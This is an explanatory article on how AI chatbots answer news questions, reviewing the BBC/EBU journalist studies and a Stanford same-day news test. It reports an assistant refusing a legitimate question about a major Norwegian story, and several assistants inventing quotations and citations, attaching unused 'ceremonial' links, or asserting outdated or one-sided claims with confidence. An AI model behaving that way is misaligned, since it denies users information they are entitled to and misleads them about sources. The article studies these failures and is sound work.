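# How Reliable Chatbots Are on News Questions, and What Has Been Published About It

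## How a chatbot answers a news question

An AI assistant, or chatbot, is a product that uses a language model to answer questions in conversation, usually with the help of a web search. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, xAI's Grok and Perplexity. People use all of them for news questions, meaning questions whose right answer depends on recent events or on reporting about them. In published tests, error rates range from about 5% to about 90%. What counts as an error differs between tests, and the differences are hard to understand without knowing roughly how a chatbot produces an answer and where it can go wrong.

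### Who asks chatbots about the news

The Reuters Institute at Oxford University surveys online news consumers in several dozen countries every year for its Digital News Report. In 2025, 7% of them used chatbots for news each week, as did 15% of those under 25. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, quoted both figures when it released its own study of chatbots, and took them as a sign that assistants were already replacing search engines for many people (EBU, 2025). A year later the weekly share had reached 10%, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), with 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Most of the growth came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% call AI their main source of news. Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for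 news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. These figures cover only standalone chatbots, not the AI summaries that search engines now put above their results.

People use chatbots for more than looking up headlines. Across 45 markets, 42% of users ask follow-up questions about a story, 35% get the latest news, 34% ask for summaries and 33% ask whether a news source is reliable. An explanation of a story or a judgement about a newspaper is much harder to mark right or wrong than a date or a number, and most tests cover only dates and numbers.

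People who use chatbots are more likely to trust news from them. The Reuters Institute found that 20% of all respondents trust news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trust most news most of the time. The share who trust news from chatbots is 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to use them. A BBC survey cited in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) found that just over a third of British adults completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, reports that about half of American adults who get news from chatbots said they had seen information they believed to be wrong, and about a third said they had trouble telling true from false.

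It is harder to say how many users check the sources. In a Reuters Institute survey across 27 markets, 4% of respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original article, compared with 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. But only 9% of people in those markets use chatbots for news at all, so somewhat under half of those users say they regularly click through. The true share is probably lower, because people tend to overstate habits that reflect well on them.

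### Memory and search

A language model gets its knowledge in training. Its developers feed it a very large body of text and repeatedly adjust its internal settings so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model absorbs many facts this way, though how reliably depends on what the text contained. The knowledge cut-off is the date after which the training data holds little or nothing. A model that answers from memory, relying on its training and looking nothing up, therefore has little or no information about events after the cut-off.

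Even without web search, a chatbot can often guess the answer to a question about news from after its training cut-off. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories. The chatbots' cut-offs were all before the test. On news from the United States and Canada, they picked the right one of five options 51–61% of the time with search off, compared with 20% for blind guessing, and 89–97% of the time with search on. The guesses are good partly because much news consists of new developments in stories already covered in a model's training data. For the same reason, an answer from memory can sound up to date.

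A chatbot can use retrieval to cover events after the model's training cut-off. It searches for and selects web pages before the model writes its answer. Retrieval also introduces several new kinds of error.

### From question to answer

Suppose an earthquake strikes a mountain province early on a Monday. The national disaster agency counts 120 dead by Monday evening, 480 by Tuesday evening and at least 1,150 by Wednesday afternoon. Reports giving each of these figures stay online, and volunteers keep editing an encyclopedia page about the disaster. On Wednesday evening someone asks a chatbot, "How many people died in the earthquake?"

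The model usually decides whether to search the web before it answers. *Web search tool*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists recent events, current statistics and facts about people or organisations that may have changed as reasons for Claude to search. Claude answers directly when the question concerns established facts, mathematics or basic science. Google describes a similar judgement for Gemini, which searches if a search could improve the answer. The model can fail to search when a question looks settled, such as "Who is the Pope?", which can have the same answer for years. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Gemini that question on 29 May 2025, more than five weeks after Pope Francis died, Gemini named Francis and gave no source, which strongly suggests that it answered from memory. A chatbot that treated the earthquake question this way would have no record of Monday's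 disaster and might give the toll of an older one.

If ChatGPT does search, it typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries for outside search providers, and may send narrower ones after the first results come in, according to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*. In OpenAI's example, a researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs aimed at a target called CCR8, and ChatGPT searches for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", adding a year the researcher hadn't typed. ChatGPT can also use the user's approximate location and things it has saved about the user from earlier conversations to shape the query. These additions usually help. The earthquake question needs them because it contains neither a place nor a date, but a wrong guess about either will bring back pages about some other earthquake.

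Users' mistakes get into the answer the same way. A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, such as that the earthquake struck the country next door. In tests with altered news questions, Suzgun and colleagues saw models accept the user's version of events and gather material to fit it.

Next the search service finds pages and ranks them. OpenAI says it uses several factors to rank pages but discloses little else about the process. To appear in the results, a site must let in the company's crawler, the program that fetches pages for the search index. Some publishers don't want to let crawlers in. The BBC, for example, restricts them and has threatened AI companies with legal action for taking its content without permission. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, three of the six chatbots cited the BBC in 0.2% of their answers or fewer, although every question came from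 a BBC story. Those three found most of the facts elsewhere, so an answer can still be correct when a publisher blocks crawlers, but it will rely on other sources' reporting.

Ranking can fail by returning nothing useful or by returning a page that is nearly right. Stanford HAI gives an example of the second failure. The BBC's Hindi service had reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered 10% after correctly reading an English-language industry site that gave a figure of 10–12%. In the earthquake case, Monday's agency report may be on hundreds of English-language sites, while the best account of Wednesday's count is in the local language on one site that few others link to. Suzgun and colleagues traced more than 70% of the errors in their test to retrieval.

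How much a chatbot then reads depends on the product. OpenAI's developer guide describes both a quick lookup, in which the model passes on what the search tool returns from the top results, and "agentic" search, in which the model examines the results and decides whether to look further. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches, while some comparisons take ten or more. The results go into the model's context window, the text it can work from at one time. Newer versions of Anthropic's search tool let Claude filter out irrelevant material first.

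Each result that Claude receives also comes with the date on which the site was last updated, but the figures on a page can be older than that date. An encyclopedia entry edited on Wednesday to add a photograph may still give Tuesday's earthquake toll of 480. Sometimes the date does show that a page is old, and the chatbot presents its contents as current anyway. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors that journalists found in chatbot answers, includes a statement by Copilot that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", which was based on a BBC page from 2006.

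The model then writes the answer, and it can get it wrong even with the right page in front of it. In May 2025 ChatGPT told the Swedish-language service of the Finnish broadcaster Yle that Francis was Pope, while citing a source that had the news of his successor, Leo XIV. Copilot named Francis as the current Pope and gave the date of his death in the same reply. Mixing reports can cause less obvious errors. Yle's reviewers noted in the EBU study that assistants "often combine information from articles published at different times". An answer about the earthquake might give Tuesday's death toll with Wednesday's injury count, even though no report gave those two numbers together.

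Chatbots can also drop qualifiers and conditions when they write an answer. In another case from the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT told the Belgian broadcaster VRT that climate change had intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events in 2024. In the source, only 29 of the 219 events had enough data to tell, so the share was 25 of 29, or nearly all of them. A chatbot can similarly shorten "at least 1,150 dead" to "1,150 dead", and readers then mistake a running count for a final one.

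The last step is adding citations. Google's Gemini supplies a web address for a specific passage of the answer and marks where that passage starts and ends. Anthropic also quotes up to 150 characters of the cited page so that readers can compare it with the answer. Neither method guarantees that the page supports the answer. In examples from the EBU toolkit, ChatGPT gave precise Chinese export figures that appear in neither of the two sources it cited, and Gemini linked to articles by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that never existed. When asked about the deaths in the 2025 Myanmar earthquake, Perplexity listed 19 links but referred to only three of them. OpenAI warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect", and advises users to open the source and check its date.

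### Factuality and verifiability

Factuality and verifiability are separate measures of an answer's quality. Factuality is whether the answer's claims are true on the date the chatbot gives it, and verifiability is whether the sources it cites exist, can be opened and support the claims attached to them.

Suppose one chatbot answers the earthquake question on Wednesday evening with "480" and links to a newspaper article from Tuesday. The link works and the article contains the number, so the answer is verifiable, but it is false. Another chatbot correctly answers "at least 1,150" but links to an address that does not exist. The reader cannot tell from this link whether the number is true or made up. If the link had led to Tuesday's article instead, a careful reader would probably have concluded that the chatbot was wrong.

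The EBU toolkit includes an example much like the first of these mistakes. In 2025, Copilot told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had yet to join. It accurately cited a CBC story from 2023, but Sweden had joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members by the time Copilot answered.

Copilot's answer on NATO and the other chatbot's answer of "480" would pass a test that only compares answers with their citations, but fail one that only compares them with a list of correct answers. The answer that gave the right number but cited a dead link would pass the second test. A chatbot can therefore do well in one study and badly in another with the same answers.

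The date in the definition of factuality matters too. A death toll of 480 was a correct answer on Tuesday night. Anyone marking answers about a developing story has to establish when each answer was given, or they may penalise a chatbot for being more up to date than the answer sheet. The safest answer gives the date and source of the count. For example, "the disaster agency had counted at least 1,150 dead by Wednesday afternoon" remains true even if the toll later rises.

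Chatbots have had trouble reporting death tolls even when the count has had time to settle. For the EBU study, broadcasters asked four assistants in late May and early June 2025 how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, which had struck about two months earlier. The journalists who reviewed the answers found significant problems in 47% of them, not counting faults in sourcing.

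## The BBC and EBU reviews by journalists

The 47% for the Myanmar question comes from the larger of two reviews in which broadcasters had their own journalists mark chatbots' answers. The BBC did the first alone, on answers from December 2024, and published it in February 2025. The second, which the BBC led with the EBU, covered 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages and came out in October 2025. In the second review, the journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers. They found no significant accuracy problem in more than half of those answers, many of which instead had missing or unsuitable sources.

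### The first round

The BBC put 100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and asked them to use BBC News sources where possible. It told Owen (2025) that it had changed its robots.txt file, which lists what crawlers may fetch from a site, so that the assistants could read its stories during the test. Tobitt (2025) reports in *Most generative AI responses based on news content contain inaccuracies* that BBC journalists who knew the subjects rated the answers on seven criteria, including accuracy, attribution, impartiality and context.

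Of the 362 answers the journalists rated, 51% had a significant issue and about nine in ten had some issue. Gemini had the highest share with significant issues (over 60%) and Perplexity the lowest (just over 40%). Among answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced a wrong statement, number or date. Sixty-two answers quoted the BBC, and eight quotations differed from the cited article or did not appear in it, which the BBC counted as a 13% error rate.

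Some mistakes concerned practical advice. Gemini said Britain's National Health Service (NHS) recommends that smokers quit by methods other than vaping, but the NHS does recommend vaping as a way to quit. Other mistakes came from old material. Copilot used a single BBC live page from 2022 to answer a question about the latest in the Scottish independence debate. In December 2024, five months after Ismail Haniyeh was assassinated, ChatGPT described him as part of the Hamas leadership. Peter Archer, who runs the BBC's work on generative AI, told Borchardt (2025) that the BBC had expected some inaccuracy, but perhaps not as much as it found.

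### How the second round worked

The BBC and the EBU drew up 30 core questions from what their audiences had typed into search engines, such as "Who is the Pope?", "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" They started with a longer list and kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They did not consider difficulty or try to trick the assistants.

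Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and four asked them in English. Yle asked them in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers from each of the four assistants, for a possible total of 2,760 answers. After the EBU excluded refusals, failed attempts and answers that no one was available to mark, 2,709 remained. Some broadcasters added questions on local stories, which produced another 353 answers. The EBU excludes these from its percentages unless it says otherwise, but takes some of its examples from them.

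The broadcasters collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025. They used the free versions with default settings, which meant GPT-4o for ChatGPT and 2.5 Flash for Gemini. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. The broadcasters asked each question in a new chat, after a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible."

The 271 journalists who marked the answers used five criteria:

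- accuracy, meaning whether the facts are right and, as a separate question, whether direct quotations match the cited source;
- sourcing, meaning whether the cited sources support the claims;
- opinion and fact, meaning whether a reader can tell one from the other;
- editorialisation, meaning whether the assistant adds a point of view that readers could attribute to the broadcaster;
- context, meaning whether a non-expert gets enough information and relevant viewpoints to understand the answer.

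On each one, a journalist could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". For accuracy, "some issues" meant minor inaccuracies that would not materially mislead a reader, and "significant issues" meant inaccuracies that could. In the previous section's earthquake example, "1,150 dead" for "at least 1,150" would probably count as "some" and Tuesday's toll of 480 as "significant". The journalists judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against the assistant.

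An answer counted toward the 45% if it had a significant issue on any one criterion. The EBU also counted every answer without a link to a specific page as having a significant sourcing issue. A correct and complete answer with no link therefore counted toward the 45% just as much as one that named a dead man as the current Pope.

### What the journalists found

Including minor issues, 81% of answers had a problem. Significant sourcing issues affected 31% of answers, accuracy issues 20% and context issues 14%. Confusion of opinion with fact affected about 6%, and editorialisation affected about 6% of the answers that used or mentioned the broadcaster's content. The accuracy figure includes both wrong facts and wrong quotations, which the table lists separately.

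| Share of answers with significant issues | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any criterion | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Facts | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations (answers with a direct quotation) | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Excluding Gemini lowers the share of answers with any significant issue from 45% to about 34%, and the share with a significant sourcing issue from 31% to 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers. In 54%, it made a claim about its sources that was wrong or that nobody could check, usually by naming a broadcaster without linking to it. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini listed the main factors "according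 to CBC News" but cited five sources, none from CBC.

Gemini had the fewest answers with significant factual errors, 94 out of 675. Its answers were somewhat more often accurate than ChatGPT's but much harder to verify. The gap in accuracy may be smaller than it looks, because errors are harder to find when an answer gives no sources. Some journalists said a single answer could take several hours to check.

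Copilot's weakness was context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed this to Copilot's answers being the shortest of the four. Copilot also quoted and misquoted people least often. Across all four assistants, 1,053 answers contained direct quotations, and 12% of those answers had a significant problem with the quotations.

The EBU announced the results in a press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content 45%* (2025). The title overstates the result, since an answer could fall into the 45% without misrepresenting any news story. Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's content, 15% got that content significantly wrong, including by misquoting it. That figure is closer to what the title describes.

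### Which questions went wrong

The EBU ranked the core questions by how often the answers had significant issues, leaving sourcing aside. Each percentage rests on about 90 answers.

| Most often flagged | Share | Least often flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether Trump is starting a trade war | 48% | Number of host countries for the 2026 World Cup | 9% |
| Death toll of the Myanmar earthquake | 47% | Elon Musk's place of origin | 14% |
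| Reasons for the US bombing of Yemen | 46% | Why NASA astronauts got stuck in space | 16% |
| Trump's method of calculating tariffs | 46% | Why Zelensky avoids suits | 16% |
| Whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator | 40% | Trump's reasons for wanting Greenland | 16% |
| Whether climate change is getting better | 38% | Whether Türkiye belongs to the EU | 18% |

Most of the questions in the right-hand column have short answers that had not changed for months. The harder questions concerned changing figures, long chains of events or disputed matters. On the earthquake, several assistants mentioned a United States Geological Survey forecast of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths. The forecast came from a model run just after the earthquake, which estimated a 35% probability that the toll would fall in that range. Perplexity told the Italian broadcaster Rai that nobody had officially confirmed these figures,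 which makes them sound like a count awaiting confirmation.

When Radio-Canada asked about the tariffs, Copilot said that the United States was charging its trading partners the equivalent of what they charged it. That was the White House's explanation, and several economists had rejected it. An answer like this can match its source closely and still fail, because it presents one side's claim as fact. What counts as a good answer to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" also depends partly on the reviewer's standards, so the 40% for that question is less reliable than the 9% for the World Cup.

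### Three wrong Popes and a rewritten quotation

Three answers mentioned in the previous section still named Francis as Pope after his death on 21 April 2025. They made the same factual error, but their sourcing was quite different.

ChatGPT, which answered Yle on 28 May, linked to a Yle article for the claim. It then added, correctly, that Francis was elected in March 2013 and was the first Latin American and first Jesuit pope. For this it cited the English Wikipedia entry on Yle, the broadcaster, which contains nothing of the kind. The prompt had asked for Yle sources, and ChatGPT may have picked the page for its name alone. (The news agency's story, Reuters' *New research shows, AI assistants make widespread errors about news* (2025), puts ChatGPT's mistake "several months" after Francis's death. The dates make it just over five weeks.)

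Copilot's reply to NOS on 30 May named Francis as Pope but also gave the date of his death, citing the Dutch Wikipedia page on him for both. Anyone who read the whole reply would see that something was wrong, although Copilot did not name his successor. Gemini, which NOS had asked a day earlier, gave no link and suggested searching the NOS website for articles about "Pope Francis". A reader who did so would probably have found the news of his death.

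Misquotations are harder to notice, because the gist is often right. The BBC asked Perplexity why refuse collectors in Birmingham had gone on strike. Perplexity attributed a sentence to Sharon Graham, general secretary of the Unite union, under the heading "Key Quotes" and linked to the BBC article that quoted her. In the article she calls the pay cuts, worth up to £8,000, "savage" and says that members "can't afford" them "with no mitigation". Perplexity kept the figure but changed nearly every other phrase, so that members "cannot withstand" "drastic pay reductions" "without any compensation".

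This would be a passable paraphrase, apart from the ending. Mitigation could mean phasing the cuts in or offering other posts, while compensation suggests a payment. It is false as a quotation because Graham did not say those words. The link at least lets a reader compare the two versions. The same answer also quoted the union and a city council spokesperson, but BBC staff could not find either quotation in the cited articles or anywhere else.

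### Confidence and refusals

The assistants refused 17 of the 3,113 core and local questions, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that audits chatbots for false claims, also saw refusals fall over a similar period. A low refusal rate is good when the assistant can answer. For example, Copilot told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the "Frosta case", in which a small-town doctor was accused of abusing patients, was off-limits, although it was one of the biggest stories in Norway and NRK had covered it at length.

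More often the assistants answered when they should have expressed doubt. One BBC reviewer wrote that Gemini had filled a gap with explanation, where a good journalist would "explain the limits of what we know to be true". When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini called the idea a misconception and suggested that science fiction films might have confused the user. But two astronauts had just spent nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. Gemini gave Yle much the same answer in Finnish.

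Perplexity made a stranger mistake in an answer for the Georgian broadcaster GPB, whose website is 1tv.ge. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing about it on 1tv.ge and concluded that, according to the site, he had not.

Long lists of links can make an answer look better researched than it is. Perplexity gave the Belgian broadcaster VRT nine VRT links in an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, but used only three. The unused links included an article on first-class train seats and one from 2012 about a mumps outbreak. Yle's reviewers called such references "ceremonial citations".

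The journalists did not score tone, so this review does not show how often the assistants sounded too sure. The refusal count is a poor substitute, because an assistant can answer a question and still say that the evidence is thin. The BBC/EBU toolkit counts both an over-confident tone and refusing legitimate questions as errors.

### Whether the assistants improved

Only the BBC took part in both rounds, so only its results can be compared over time. It compared 362 answers from December 2024 with 237 from May and June 2025, including answers to questions it had added. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Accuracy issues fell from 31% to 25%, context issues from 22% to 13%, and confusion of opinion with fact from 12% to 3%.

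With samples of this size, chance alone is very unlikely to produce a 14-point fall, but it could produce the six-point fall in accuracy issues. That smaller fall also comes mostly from Gemini, whose rate of accuracy issues dropped from 46% to 25%, enough by itself to lower the average for the four assistants by about five points. Copilot also improved, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not.

The BBC also changed which versions of the chatbots it tested. In the first round it used ChatGPT Enterprise, Copilot Pro, Perplexity Pro and the standard version of Gemini, and in the second it used free versions of all four. If paid versions give better answers, the switch would hide some of the progress made by ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, which may partly explain why Gemini improved more. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o both times, so its flat accuracy result is not very surprising.

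The choice of questions probably had the opposite effect, because the second set was easier. With 22 broadcasters to coordinate, the organisers had to settle the list further ahead than the BBC had in 2024, so fewer of the stories were still developing when the assistants answered. Assistants are known to struggle with developing stories. The method and the BBC's definitions of its main statistics also changed slightly. The BBC's answers probably got better between the December and June rounds, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

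### How the design affects the figures

The request to use a particular broadcaster's sources is the largest departure from ordinary use. The organisers wanted to see how assistants treat the broadcasters' journalism, and they told reviewers not to penalise answers for relying on other outlets. But the request may have caused some of the sourcing errors. The EBU suggests that Gemini may have written "according to NPR" in response to the request, without finding anything from NPR. This should be less likely when someone simply types a question, so the 72% figure for Gemini's sourcing is the least safe to apply to everyday use. The request has no obvious effect on whether an assistant names the correct Pope.

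Radio-Canada got an answer from ChatGPT that Donald Trump's trade war was aimed mainly at Canada and Mexico, while VRT in Belgium got an answer from Perplexity that it was aimed mainly at the European Union. The EBU presents this as an example of different users getting different facts. But the two broadcasters used different assistants and asked for different sources, so the user's location may have had little to do with it.

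Many of the broadcasters normally block AI crawlers but lifted the blocks before and during the test, which should have made the answers about their stories better than the ones people usually get. Even so, ChatGPT and Perplexity sometimes told NRK that it had not covered a topic or that they could not reach its content, and then listed links to NRK's site. The test used the free versions, which are probably what most people use, so the results show little about what subscribers got.

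The reviewers' employers have a stake in the outcome. EBU members want more control over how AI companies use their journalism and are pressing regulators to enforce existing laws. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several Canadian media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025), a report by Germany's international broadcaster DW on its part in the study, mentions "Facts In: Facts Out", a joint campaign by the EBU and other media groups. The review criteria also reflect this stake. For example, Gemini told SVT that critics of Orbán included SVT, which did more harm to SVT's reputation for impartiality than to a reader's understanding of Hungary.

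This does not mean that the journalists marked unfairly. They did not know which assistant had written each answer, which protects comparisons between assistants, such as Gemini and ChatGPT, from bias. But a reviewer who distrusted all chatbots could still have marked them all severely, making the overall results look worse. The published examples are stronger evidence on this point because anyone can check the facts, such as who was Pope in May 2025.

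The EBU did not report inter-rater agreement, which measures how often independent graders give the same verdict, corrected for chance (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). To make the reviews more consistent, it gave reviewers written and video briefings with examples of "some" and "significant" issues, and each broadcaster's project team checked that every significant issue had clear evidence behind it. These checks were better suited to removing false alarms than to finding errors reviewers had missed, and they do not show whether journalists in different countries would have rated the same answer the same way.

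The results from different broadcasters give some reason to doubt that reviewers marked answers consistently. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters, and the share with accuracy issues from 8% to 40%. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, nearly all the shares with significant issues should fall between about 36% and 54% if the true rate were 45% everywhere. The assistants may well be worse in some languages, and the EBU found that they left out links less often in English. But DW and the BBC both asked their questions in English, and DW found significant issues in 53% of answers while the BBC found them in 37%. The questions each broadcaster added may explain part of the gap. The EBU accepts that differences in marking probably contributed to the variation and warns against using the study to rank countries or languages. The average over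 271 reviewers is steadier than any one broadcaster's figure, but it still depends on how they distinguished "some" issues from "significant" ones.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI was the only company to respond immediately to the first round, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Computing's *BBC releases damning research into AI news accuracy* quotes two statements from the company. In one, OpenAI said it supports publishers by helping 300 million weekly ChatGPT users find good content through summaries, quotations and links. In the other, it said it had worked with partners to make citations more accurate and would keep improving search results. OpenAI did not dispute the BBC's error rates or give any of its own in either statement.

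When the second round came out, Reuters asked the companies for comment and printed only their earlier statements. Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini. OpenAI and Microsoft had said they were working to reduce hallucinations, meaning false or misleading statements a model generates. Perplexity's website gave a factual accuracy of 93.9% for one of its "Deep Research" modes, a different product from the free default search the broadcasters had tested.

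By 16 October 2025, days before the EBU published its report, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the free version of ChatGPT. The EBU urged developers to publish regular results of their own and said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. No third round seems to have followed by the summer of 2026. At a United Nations side event in Geneva that July, the EBU was still citing the 45% figure from the year before (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

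## The Stanford test on same-day news

The EBU collected its answers in the spring of 2025, from models that their makers have since replaced. From 9 to 22 February 2026, eight researchers, most of them at Stanford University, put 2,100 questions about news that was only hours old to six newer models with web search on. Each question asked for a single fact and offered five possible answers, so a program could do the marking, whereas the BBC and the EBU had asked journalists to judge whole answers. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, got 95.6% right and the weakest, GPT-4o mini, got 69.0%.

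### Questions and wrong options

Each day a program collected the top stories from six BBC services: US & Canada, Afrique (in French), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Gemini 3 Flash, one of the six models in the test, then wrote 25 questions for each service. On their study's web page, *Commercial AI chatbots are becoming news intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues say the questions target details such as exact figures, named sources and places, which usually appear only in the original article. The wrong options had to be plausible but contradict the article, so a chatbot that relied on a different story about the same subject would tend to pick one of them.

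One question from 20 February was about how much tariff revenue the US had collected the year before. The options were $110 billion, $150 billion, $210 billion, $240 billion and $320 billion, and the BBC's figure was $240 billion. Gemini 3 Pro found several figures, including a rate of $240 billion a year from the Yale Budget Lab, $264 billion from the Cato Institute and $287 billion on Wikipedia. It also found a November report that the US had collected more than $320 billion so far that year, and it chose $320 billion.

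The researchers sent the questions through the companies' APIs, the interfaces that software developers use, at about 3 p.m. in each region. Every question included the day's date. They instructed the model to reason before choosing an option and to cite any sources it consulted. The OpenAI models tested were relatively old. GPT-5's knowledge cut-off was September 2024 and GPT-4o mini's was October 2023, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 two months before the test began.

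### Accuracy with and without options

On 6 April the researchers ran a smaller test to see how much the five options had helped. They asked 150 new questions twice, once with options and once without.

| Model | 14 days, all services | US & Canada | Hindi | 6 April, with options | 6 April, without options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 97% | 90% | 93% | 78–79% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 97% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
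| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 96% | 88% | 97% | 82–86% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96% | 82% | 93% | 75–77% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 89% | 75% | 81% | 65–66% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 74% | 55% | 69% | 45–47% |

Over the 14 days, Gemini 3 Flash got about one in 23 questions wrong and GPT-5 about one in seven. In the April test, accuracy across all models fell from 87% with answer options to 70–71% without them. Options let a chatbot rule out answers that don't fit what it has found, or guess when it has found nothing. The drop was smallest for Gemini 3 Pro (11 points) and largest for GPT-4o mini (22 points). Gemini 3 Pro's April scores leave out Hindi and French because its results in those languages were incomplete, and this probably makes it look better than it otherwise would.

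Three language models graded the replies to questions asked without answer options. All three gave the same verdict on 95% of the replies, and their inter-rater agreement was 0.915. They accepted paraphrases and close rounding but marked "I could not find" as wrong, just like a false figure. The error rate of about 30% without options therefore includes some replies that admitted to finding no answer.

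Suzgun and colleagues say that the models ranked the same in both formats, but in their own figures Claude came second with options and fourth without. The differences are tiny, though, and with options a single question separated Claude from Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. It is safer to say that four models were close together at the top and that GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini trailed them in both formats.

### Where the answers went wrong

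The six models gave 1,497 wrong answers in the main test. Three language models sorted these into eight types by majority vote.

| Type of error | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8% | The chatbot found nothing relevant, or too little |
| Source divergence | 32.7% | It found a relevant source that gave different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2% | It had the right information but submitted a wrong or unreadable answer |
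| Inference override | 8.2% | It preferred its own reasoning or prior beliefs to the evidence it had found |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5% | It attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
| Reading comprehension | 3.3% | It found the right source and misread it |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8% | It confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5% | It dropped or misapplied a qualifier such as "proposed" |

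The earlier question about the share of Indians among the world's merchant sailors is a typical case of source divergence. The options were 5%, 7%, 10%, 12% and 15%. BBC Hindi reported 7%, while English-language shipping sources give 10–12%. GPT-5 answered 10% in a single sentence.

GPT-5 had not invented anything, and the question did not mention the BBC or specify a source. The two figures may cover different dates or define the workforce differently, and the researchers scored the BBC's as correct without deciding which was better. The test therefore measures agreement with a BBC article. That is usually the same as being factually correct, but it may not be for the question about the sailors.

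Some formatting errors would not have misled a reader. When asked which Indian government department houses the country's foreign intelligence agency, GPT-5 correctly explained that it was the Cabinet Secretariat, option D, but then submitted A.

Retrieval failure and source divergence together make up 71.5% of the errors. Suzgun and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the bottleneck and that models almost always extract the right answer once they have the right source. But the table mostly describes the two weakest models, since their accuracy scores imply that GPT-4o mini made about 43% of all the errors and GPT-5 another 21%. Inference override caused 21% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with 6–10% for the other models. The percentages are also less certain than they look, because all three judges agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, and a fixed order of priority settled the 141 cases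 on which all three disagreed.

Research on two newer models suggests the opposite. Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, gave GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 144 English questions with fast-changing answers. When a model got one wrong, the researchers checked whether its search results had contained the necessary facts. Then they gave it only the right pages and asked again. If it answered correctly this time, they put the other search results back to see whether those had misled it.

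Of the failures reviewed, 89% of GPT-5.4's and all of Gemini's involved a mistake after retrieval. A bad query or failed search was involved in 28% of GPT-5.4's failures and 23% of Gemini's (one failure can involve both kinds of mistake). The samples are small, since the percentages and significance tests correspond to 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini. The questions were also unusually hard. Nearly half came from a collection whose makers had revised each question until leading models failed it.

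The two groups disagree partly because they label errors differently. Gemini 3 Pro had the Yale figure of $240 billion for tariff revenues in its search results but chose $320 billion. Claude found two articles putting the budget of the Canadian series *Heated Rivalry* at less than C$5 million an episode, as the BBC had, but chose C$3.6 million because a student magazine gave $3.6 million. (The BBC's article gives $3.6 million as the equivalent in US dollars.) Hu and colleagues would count such errors as mistakes after retrieval, but they can be classed as source divergence under the Stanford scheme because the answer rests on the wrong source. The 71.5% is therefore best read as the share of errors in which a chatbot lacked the right material or answered from something else, sometimes with the right material also in its results.

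In a further experiment, Hu and colleagues supplied the pages themselves and varied which others they included with the right ones. GPT-5.4 mini answered 71% of the questions correctly from the right pages alone. Adding outdated pages lowered this to 65%, and also adding pages on a slightly different matter, such as a US figure where the question asked for a worldwide one, lowered it to 56%. Models seem to have learned to select the newest page, which doesn't help when that page answers a different question.

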